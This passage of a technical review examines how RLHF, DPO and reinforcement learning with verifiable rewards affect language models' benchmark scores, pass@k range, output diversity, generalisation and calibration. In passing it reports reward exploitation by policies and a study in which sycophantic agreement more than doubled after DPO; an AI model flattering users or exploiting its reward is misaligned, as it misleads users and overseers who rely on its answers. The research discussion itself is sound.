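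The same experiment gave a different pattern on LiveCodeBench. DPO alone raised the SFT model's score by 7.3 points and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 2.9, but the two together raised it by only 5.6, so applying reinforcement learning to the DPO model slightly lowered its score.

In Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF comes before separate reinforcement learning stages for precise instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table gained 14.4 points on LiveCodeBench between SFT and the end of training. RLHF added 10.5 points, and the later code stage added only 4.1. The large gain from RLHF is surprising because the researchers had removed mathematics and competitive programming from its prompts.

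Wang and colleagues explain that RLHF made the model less wordy and repetitive, so it could finish more of its reasoning within the 64,000-token limit. During RLHF they allowed only 12,000 tokens, and unfinished answers usually received low rewards. Part of the coding gain may therefore come from learning to finish in time and have little to do with human preferences. This is consistent with an experiment on another model, where replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one improved AIME 2025 results by about three points but changed coding results by less than one. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a copy of the model with a reward only for finishing and compare it with the RLHF model.

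The next stage, reinforcement learning on precise instructions, raised the IFEval score from 50.1% to 90.4%. About half of this apparent 40-point gain only repaired the damage from RLHF; the improvement over the SFT model was 19.6 points.

Wang and colleagues first tried training on mathematics and code before RLHF. They reversed the order after finding that an RLHF-trained model started with better mathematical reasoning and needed fewer steps of mathematics training. Nvidia's own *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts RLHF last, as do the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), a public training recipe. *Rufus-Air* does so because the preference reward is the easiest one for a policy to exploit. When RLHF comes last, earlier stages have probably already made most of the available gains in reasoning, so RLHF will seem to improve little except chat.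 *Rufus-Air* doesn't attribute any benchmark's overall change to a single stage, because its developers didn't run the same tests after every stage.

Later training can also hide a gain from preference training. The chat score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think rose from 69.1% after SFT to 78.6% after DPO. It then fell to 74.2% during reinforcement learning, and to 69.1% when the researchers continued that training for the 3.1 release. A comparison of only the SFT and final models would therefore show no change in chat. But over the same period of reinforcement learning, the score on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4% to 68.1%.

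When training the Instruct models with DPO, the researchers left out chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the DPO model's mathematics scores, but after reinforcement learning the model did better than one trained without the restriction. The researchers suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens available in the smaller model's training. If they had chosen between the two DPO models by benchmark scores alone, they might have discarded the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

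The token limit in the test also matters. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model, gives results at two limits. With 128,000 tokens, DPO raised the score on AIME 2026 from 81.8% to 91.3%, and the first round of reinforcement learning lowered it to 88.5%. With 64,000 tokens, on a mathematics benchmark from the same year, DPO lowered the score by 2.3 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 10.6. DPO may have made the reasoning longer, so that the lower limit cut off more answers. The evaluations also differed in other settings, so length may not be the whole explanation.

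### What an average can hide

RLHF changed Nemotron-Cascade 8B's average over 11 benchmarks by only 3.4 points, because a 20.1-point rise in chat almost cancelled a 20.7-point fall on IFEval. A developer who wants a better conversational assistant would judge this stage very differently from one who needs a model to follow exact formatting rules.

The choice of benchmarks can make the average gain even smaller. During RLHF, Nemotron-Cascade's score rose by 0.1 points on MMLU but by 20 in chat. During DPO, Olmo 3 Think 7B's score fell by 0.1 points on MMLU but rose by 5 in mathematics and 7 in code. If these developers had tested only academic knowledge, as in GPT-4's exam comparison, they would have found almost no effect.

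An average can also exaggerate how widely a gain applies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models, gives scores after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final stage that trains the model to follow a written charter. Across these stages, the 8-billion-parameter model's overall average rose from 47.3% to 55.0%, while its average on held-out benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 51.7%. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 9.0 points overall and 3.2 on the held-out benchmarks. The held-out benchmarks may be harder to improve on, but it would be unwise to expect the full overall gain on a new task. In the larger model, DPO also raised the average length of chat answers from 253 to 495 tokens, so any improvement in its chat scores at that stage needs to be checked for length bias.

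Some changes don't appear in the averages because the benchmarks don't measure them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each training stage. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The increase was smaller when DPO used only pairs judged by a GPT model than when it used only pairs of answers from a strong and a weak model.

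## New ability or better use of existing ability

A model's benchmark score can rise after reinforcement learning because the model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve once in fifty attempts. Critics who favour the second explanation say that reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to give answers that the base model (the model before this training) can already produce. Unlike the superficial alignment hypothesis, this claim is compatible with the training improving more than style.

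Most of the evidence comes from RLVR, not RLHF, because looking for rare successes among hundreds of attempts requires an automatic check of correctness, and there is no such check for helpfulness. Part of the argument should still apply to RLHF. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) argues that the two methods differ mainly in what the reward means, not in the structure of the algorithm. In both, training can directly reinforce only answers that the policy generates. The size of the effect may differ under RLHF, since a reward model scores style and tone as well as correctness. The argument also doesn't cover DPO on other models' answers, as in Olmo 3, because those answers can contain text that the policy would hardly ever generate.

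The claim that a base model can already produce any answer its trained version can is trivially true if taken literally. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero. The dispute is about what the base model can produce in a practical number of attempts.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

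The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include no correct answer. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible choices are all wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all its problems. When k equals n, the formula gives only 0 or 1 for each problem, so a pass@k curve is noisiest at its far end.

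Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test with probability 0.02. After training, it solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the others.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The curves cross at 46 attempts. Training has made a single attempt 27 times as likely to succeed, but the model can no longer solve 40% of the problems. Single-attempt accuracy alone would not show this loss.

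### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for such crossings in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with images. The trained models led on single attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

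The trained models solved few problems that their starting models had missed. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed, while the starting model solved four that the trained model missed.

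The training algorithm helps explain this. GRPO, which most of these models used, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time gets at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of eight. Training therefore gets most of its signal from problems the model can already solve fairly often.

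Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 821 problems kept out of training.

| | Base model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely fell. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

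Some of Yue and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that base models overtook trained ones on every benchmark. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the same 821 problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model. All six scored higher than the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each of these gains amounts to a few problems. In these controlled runs, the range of problems the models could solve stayed about the same at first and shrank with longer training.

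Supervised fine-tuning can increase the number of problems a model solves over many attempts, even when reinforcement learning on the same data reduces it. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with each method. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning was better on single attempts, with 40.8% correct against 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 55.2% of the problems, while the base model solved 63.2% and the supervised model 66.9%. Supervised fine-tuning may have helped here because example answers can contain steps that the base model would not have found by sampling.

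### Lucky guesses

One objection to this evidence is that when k is large, a model can succeed by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and most automatic checks cover only the final answer. If a model that doesn't understand a problem guesses the right number once in a thousand attempts, it has a 64% chance of "solving" the problem in 1,024 attempts and is almost certain to do so in 8,192. This probably favours base models, because their guesses are more varied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, counted 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts by a base model and 8.0 after reinforcement learning.

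To test the objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. For the trained model, they found valid solutions to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, after removing the ones that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions to five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The crossing also appeared in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by accident.

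Luck therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but the AIME checks cover only about a dozen cases, and their standard was generous. One of the two base-model solutions printed as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel. The model added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Its formula was sound, so the solution was more than a guess, but a strict marker would have rejected it.

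### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Another reply is that most of the models had trained too briefly, on mathematics and code that they already knew well from pretraining. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of puzzle, with several measures to keep it exploring, and argued that this extended what the model could solve.

Wu and colleagues, a team that includes some of the ProRL researchers, later tested two of these models on about 3,400 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Sampling luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is real. It may be somewhat overstated, because with this many attempts, a question can count as solved even if wrong answers are only rarely accepted.

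In their tests of the first version, the results depended heavily on the task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the base model in 12%, yet both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% on single attempts and the base model 4%, but at 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, with 40% to the trained model's 30%. On three other puzzles, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts the researchers tried. Of the second version's 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL argument that training adds more where pretraining has covered less.

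*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) further supports that argument. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on six kinds of task. Mathematics, code and science scores rose even when the training problems came from another field, which suggests that training mostly drew out existing ability. Scores on logic puzzles, program simulation and table reading improved meaningfully only after training on the same kind of task. On zebra puzzles, which use clues to determine who owns what, the trained models also beat their base models on pass@k. On other tasks the result varied with model size and sampling settings. For the cross-domain comparison, the researchers kept the version of each model with the highest average score on the test tasks, which probably overstates the gains slightly.

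By practising on easier problems and reusing the steps, a model could learn to solve a problem that it never solved before. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) saw something similar with supervised training in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*. They fine-tuned models on correct answers to problems that the models had missed at first but solved within eight more attempts. Afterwards, the models also solved some test problems that they had failed in every earlier attempt. Eight attempts are few, so the original models may have been able to solve many of those problems with more attempts.

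### What changes inside the answers

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gain in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly before the training and correctly afterwards, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Because the original model could already solve these problems fairly often, the result is little evidence about hard ones. Even for similar problems, 29 successes out of 29 are compatible with the original model being unable to solve up to about one in ten.

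Du and colleagues also measured correctness separately from formatting. The training reward counted an answer only if it was between certain markers. After another small model was trained briefly, the share of its answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. They then identified internal features that training had strengthened, mostly ones for step breaks, mathematical symbols and other formatting. Strengthening these features in the untrained model raised its share of correct and properly marked answers to 19.2%, about as high as the trained model's.

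After 2,000 further training steps, the strict score reached 40.8%, and the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. So about 11 of the 36 points gained on the strict score came from more correct answers. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 120 problems. The usual margin of error on that 11-point rise would then be about 12 points, or less if the two models tended to solve the same problems, so a modest gain in reasoning is plausible but not well established.

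A good prompt could produce part of the gain from training. With a few worked examples, the base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, the examples raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. A critic would be right to call the gain from training incremental on GSM8K, but not on MATH500.

Zhang and colleagues used 120 AIME problems and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers, but compared the two models' most likely tokens at each step and used the trained model's token wherever they differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens.

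| How the answer was produced | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The inserted tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. The trained model's habitual opening word, "Alright", recovered about a third of the gain by itself. The later choices were harder to imitate. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but inserting that word into the base model's answers by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%.

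The base model wrote 96% of each successful answer, which fits the view that it already has most of what it needs. But the other 4% of an average 6,200-token answer is about 250 token choices, and each affects everything that follows. The result also weakens an argument by Yue and colleagues, who found that the trained model's answers were, token for token, quite likely under the base model, and concluded that the base model already had the reasoning. An answer can be likely on average even if the base model would rarely make a few decisive choices in it. Their measurement also covered only two problems.

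At 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, so by that measure training had added nothing. Answers generated by mixing the two models solved 67.5%. Chance would not easily explain the lead over the trained model, but it might explain the lead over the base model. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created new reasoning, but their result shows that a trained model's own pass@k can understate the value of the choices it has learned. The method is a diagnostic tool rather than a low-compute alternative to training, because both models have to run at every step.

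*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence for amplification. It reports that a model's weights move in nearly a straight line during training, and interprets this as the strengthening of reasoning patterns that dominate from the earliest stages. Du and colleagues likewise found that about 86% of feature strengthening took place in the first 50 steps.

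### Random rewards and small tests

If training mostly brings out existing ability, even a bad reward might help. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that models improved after training with random or incorrect rewards, and Du and colleagues describe this as drawing out what the models had learned in pretraining. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any gain from it must have another cause, possibly a change in format or a shift towards a style of reasoning that already worked well.

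Training a model with random rewards provides a useful baseline. If correct rewards raise a score by 25 points and random ones raise it by 15, only about 10 points depend on the rewards being correct. Studies that compare a trained model only with its starting point can't separate those 10 points from the other 15. Much of this literature also relies on Qwen models, whose pretraining may have given them an unusual amount of mathematical ability that almost any training can bring out.

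Many of the disputed gains are also small compared with the noise in the tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) pointed out how much scores on small reasoning tests vary with the random seed. One year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem and tries each once, its score has a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by ten points.

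Averaging over 16 attempts per problem reduces the standard deviation in this example to 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues evaluated one trained model six times on AIME 2025 and got scores from 20.4% to 23.3%. Their base model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 in an experiment with eight attempts per problem and 12.5% in another with 16. A paper that claims a two-point gain on such a test needs repeated evaluations of both models.

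More attempts make the score on these 30 questions more precise, but another 30 questions might favour the other model. This is also true of pass@k. In Wu and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, the base model scored 93.3% at 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model scored 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Their result for all 3,400 questions is much stronger evidence.

### Why better use can be enough

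Someone who asks an assistant a question usually gets one answer and can't easily check it. A rise in the success rate from 2% to 54% gives this person a tool that is right more often than not instead of one that is almost always wrong, even if the model has learned nothing new. With the base model, the user would need 50 attempts on average to get a correct answer, or 149 for a 95% chance of at least one, and would also need a way to recognise it. Taking the most common answer wouldn't help much, because an answer that appears 2% of the time is unlikely to be the most common.

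Liu and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling their training could save. On a test of logical reasoning, their fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on single attempts from 50.3% to 62.6%. Across tests of Llama and a Mistral model, one answer from the tuned model was about as accurate as the best of two to four answers from the original, picked by a perfect checker. The training was supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning that produced the same gains would save as much sampling.

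The loss of range matters more to someone who can make many attempts and check them easily, such as a mathematician with a program that verifies proofs. In the example with the crossing curves, this user would do better with the base model, which solves nearly every problem within 256 attempts. The loss may also matter to a developer who plans more reinforcement learning, since the next round can learn only from successes the model still produces.

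## RLHF on unfamiliar inputs, and what it costs elsewhere

The claim that RLHF generalises may mean that the trained model does well on new prompts similar to its training prompts, on tasks or languages absent from its training, or with people whose preferences differ from the raters'. Each claim needs its own test, since a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

To test a model on new prompts of the same kind, researchers only need to set aside a random share of the prompts before training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) notes that almost all earlier RLHF work ran only this test. To test a new task or language, researchers have to keep it out of the example answers, the comparisons and the reinforcement learning prompts, then check whether the RLHF model's performance drops more or less than a baseline's.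 They can't easily keep a task out of pretraining, so this shows whether the effects of fine-tuning carry over, not whether the model can do something entirely new to it. To test other people's preferences, they can reuse the same prompts, but they need judges from groups that supplied no comparisons, and a separate win rate for each group. InstructGPT's second group of raters was only a weak test of this because they were hired from the same suppliers as the first.

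A test set held out at random from the training data can miss a complete failure on other inputs. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with a B label, because the model had learned to answer as Alice. A test on new A questions would have shown only the gain. The researchers designed the model to fail, and the reward involved no human preferences, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not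 how common they are.

### RLHF against simpler methods on shifted tests

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT and with best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. All the models in the main experiments started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' data. For general instructions, they used already trained models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier research project. They chose training settings using only data similar to the training data, as a developer who can't foresee users' requests would have to.

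GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. Both RLHF and best-of-16 had higher win rates than SFT on every test, familiar or shifted. The table gives the results on the shifted tests.

| Shifted test | What changed from training | Order by win rate | Drop from the familiar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | News articles instead of Reddit posts | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
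| AlpacaEval | Instructions from other public collections | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | Several linked steps in one instruction | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

Kirk and colleagues say in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, especially under larger shifts. Whether it does depends on how generalisation is measured. Suppose RLHF wins 50% of comparisons on familiar prompts and 40% on unfamiliar ones, while SFT wins 40% and 30%. A user would rightly prefer RLHF, which is better on both tests, but both methods lose ten points, so its advantage carries over without growing. The results on the news articles and AlpacaEval were similar, and Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed once performance on familiar inputs is taken into account. Direct comparisons were slightly more favourable to RLHF, whose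 win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions.

The claim about larger shifts therefore rests mostly on Sequential Instructions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated its instructions and reference answers, as well as the answers used to train the SFT model. The test changed the structure of the requests but kept much else the same, including the use of English.

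Two human labellers also judged summaries of 25 news articles, and their ratings didn't confirm GPT-4's preference for the RLHF model. They preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. With so few articles, the margin of error on the difference between the models is about 20 points or more, so people may still prefer the RLHF summaries. On a larger set of existing news comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

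In a second set of experiments, Kirk and colleagues trained OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters on one part of the Reddit data, such as posts shorter than the median, and tested them on the rest. At the largest size, best-of-n sampling again did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. Another reward model, trained on the same source of human comparisons, scored the results. This may have favoured the two methods that rely on a reward model.

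### Narrower output

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and calculated three scores. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. The second is one minus the average cosine similarity between vectors representing the summaries' meanings, so identical summaries score zero. The third measures how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, as judged by a language model.

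They calculated each score in two ways. For diversity per post, they compared the 16 summaries of the same post. For diversity across posts, they compared one summary from each post, to detect a model that writes the same way whatever the post. The table shows the first two scores for the smallest and largest OPT models.

| Diversity score | 125M, SFT | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, SFT | 6.7B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
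| Wording, per post | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, per post | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, across posts | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, across posts | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF greatly reduces the diversity of summaries written for the same post. A meaning score of 0.06 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.94, so the largest RLHF model wrote almost the same summary 16 times. Across posts, its diversity scores equal those of the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues present their results as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike even for different inputs, and they did find a small drop in diversity across posts for LLaMA. But they also say that the trend held across OPT sizes, which their figures for the largest model contradict.

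These figures all come from summarisation. Early tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the scores were designed for short texts and the RLHF models wrote longer answers. The summarisation figures therefore don't measure how much variety RLHF removes from a chat assistant.

Less varied outputs don't matter to someone who wants one good summary, but they do matter for writing stories, finding different ways to attack a system, and sampling many answers to choose the best. Even for these uses, diversity scores count bad answers as well as good ones. If an SFT model writes 16 different stories but only 3 are good, and an RLHF model writes 5 different stories that are all good, the RLHF model offers more usable variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) considers diversity and quality together,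 as its title indicates.

Reinforcement learning can make output less varied even when two answers earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which training only changes how often a system uses each of several fixed policies. If two policies earn the same top reward, the ratio of the more common one to the other grows for as long as worse policies remain, because the system tries and reinforces the more common one more often. Suppose a system uses two equally good openings 45% and 30% of the time, and worse ones the rest of the time. As training removes the worse ones, the first opening will become more than 1.5 times as common as the second.

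Their model has no KL penalty. With a penalty, the RLHF objective is highest when equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had before RLHF, so a stronger penalty should preserve variety. But when Kirk and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0, heavier penalties generally made the summaries worse and less diverse for each post. They don't explain this, but training probably did not reach the theoretical optimum.

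*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examines the training steps separately and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect diversity in different ways. The effects also depend on whether researchers measure how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens or how much its finished answers vary. A fall in diversity after the whole procedure therefore isn't necessarily due to the reinforcement learning.

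Researchers are still looking for a way to prevent the loss of diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) propose reinforcement learning that aims for both quality and diversity, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies the loss under verifiable rewards. Some newer evidence suggests a smaller loss than in the Reddit summaries. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3 model lost only a little of the variety in its final answers. But that model was trained on mathematics and its variety was measured differently, so the result doesn't replicate the 2023 comparison.

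### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

In RLHF, both the policy and the reward model used to train it can fail on unfamiliar prompts. Kirk and colleagues could separate the two for summarisation. Their reward model picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. Human raters also agreed with each other about four points less often on news, so the reward model may have been no worse at judging news summaries. Best-of-16 sampling supports this reading, because its performance fell about as much on news as the SFT model's did. It would probably have fallen more if the reward model had also become worse at choosing summaries.

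Summarizing posts and summarizing articles are similar tasks, however. Wang and colleagues had more trouble with Nemotron-Cascade, whose prompts covered many kinds of request. When they used prompts unlike those in the reward model's comparisons, the scores were often misleading, and training became unstable or collapsed. They therefore took RLHF prompts only from the reward model's own preference data and removed those about mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

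The instability is stronger evidence than the 2%. If the 2% means percentage points and the early experiment used 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, as the published results did, the difference between two models could have a standard error of up to 1.4 points from sampling alone. Variation between training runs would add to that. Still, there was a good reason to leave the prompts out, because a program can check a mathematical answer more reliably than a reward model can.

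Restricting the prompts protects the training run, but users will still ask for things that the comparisons didn't cover. The policy will then have to generalize from what it learned on familiar prompts, without any reward to correct it.

Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better. Wang and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and their accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 92.0% to 95.2%. The smaller models gave more weight to style than to overall quality, and training against them needed extra measures, such as a KL penalty, to stay stable. The gap in RewardBench accuracy looks small for such different behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score didn't always produce the best policy, so a developer can't use this test alone to show that a reward model is safe to train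 against.

### What the generalisation bound assumes

A proof that RLHF generalises would be more convincing than a handful of test sets. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, offer one under certain assumptions. They describe each answer a to a prompt x by a list of numbers, its features φ(x, a), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. J is the usual objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, over all prompts that might occur. If the policy trains on n prompts and reaches a point where its training objective can't be improved by small changes, then with high probability

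J(best policy) − J(trained policy) ≤ c · n^(−1/2)

apart from factors that grow only with the logarithm of n. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the bound.

The result depends on a condition called feature coverage. For every possible prompt and answer, it must be possible to write

φ(x, a) = (covered part) + (remainder)

where the covered part is a combination of the directions in which answers to the training prompts differed from one another. The remainder must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

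Suppose that answers have two features, politeness and arithmetic accuracy, and that every training prompt asks for personal advice, so no answer contains arithmetic. Training can reveal the value of politeness but not the value of correct arithmetic. When a user asks a mathematics question, the arithmetic feature falls entirely in the remainder, and training on more requests for advice won't make it smaller. The condition fails, so the theorem doesn't apply to this user.

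Critics who doubt that RLHF works on unfamiliar inputs worry about exactly this case. The theorem shows that the policy will do well if no important feature remains missing as the training set grows. This gives developers a condition to check, but it doesn't show that real training data meet it. In the Alice and Bob experiment, for example, extra questions labelled A would give the model no reason to answer those labelled B.

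Li and colleagues also assume in their proof that training uses the true rewards, whereas in practice RLHF uses a learned reward model that approximates them. Over-optimisation of the reward model therefore can't occur in their setting. In their bound, n is the number of prompts, so the bound can't be used to work out how many human comparisons a developer needs.

The constant c grows when some features vary very little in the training data, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a realistic n. The bound also requires the policy to get close to the best result on its training prompts. When training uses one randomly chosen prompt at a time, the proof needs n⁴ steps to reach the n^(−1/2) rate, which is a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF took about 800 steps, each with a batch of prompts. Real training may need far fewer steps than the proof does, but the guarantee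 doesn't cover runs that short.

Li and colleagues tested their results in simulations with 24 and 32 features, and the errors shrank at the predicted rate. This supports the mathematics, but because the simulations were constructed to satisfy the coverage condition, they don't show whether it holds in practice. Li and colleagues also warn that human preferences may not be linear in the features, and that anyone who relies on the bound in a safety-critical setting could underestimate the errors.

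### Benchmark losses and how developers repair them

RLHF can also make a model worse at things it could do before. InstructGPT lost some accuracy on academic benchmarks, a loss often called the alignment tax. To reduce this loss, Ouyang and colleagues used part of each reinforcement learning update to train the model to predict ordinary text, as in pretraining. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, this reduced the tax substantially.

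Newer models can avoid much of the tax without this remedy. Wang and colleagues trained three models with neither pretraining updates nor a KL penalty in the RLHF objective. After RLHF, each scored slightly higher on MMLU, 1.7 to 3.4 points higher on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and about three points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. InstructGPT was a very different kind of model and was tested on other benchmarks, so these gains don't show which change in method made the difference.

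RLHF instead made all three Nemotron-Cascade models worse at following precise instructions, as measured by IFEval. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, dropped from 69.8% to 56.2%. Later training on precise instructions more than made up for this, and the finished models scored 82% to 90%.

That repair, instruction training, lowered the models' chat scores in early experiments, when Wang and colleagues rewarded answers only for obeying the stated constraints. Under such a reward, a badly written summary gets the full reward if it stays below the word limit. Wang and colleagues changed the method to limit the damage, but at the end of all training, chat scores were still two to four points below their level after RLHF. The 14-billion-parameter model had gained 16.2 points from RLHF and kept 12.6 of them. Other training stages came in between, so the instruction training may not be responsible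 for the whole loss.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF models may lose this calibration, because training shifts their probabilities towards the more likely answers. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also found that the model was less well calibrated after the training that followed pretraining.

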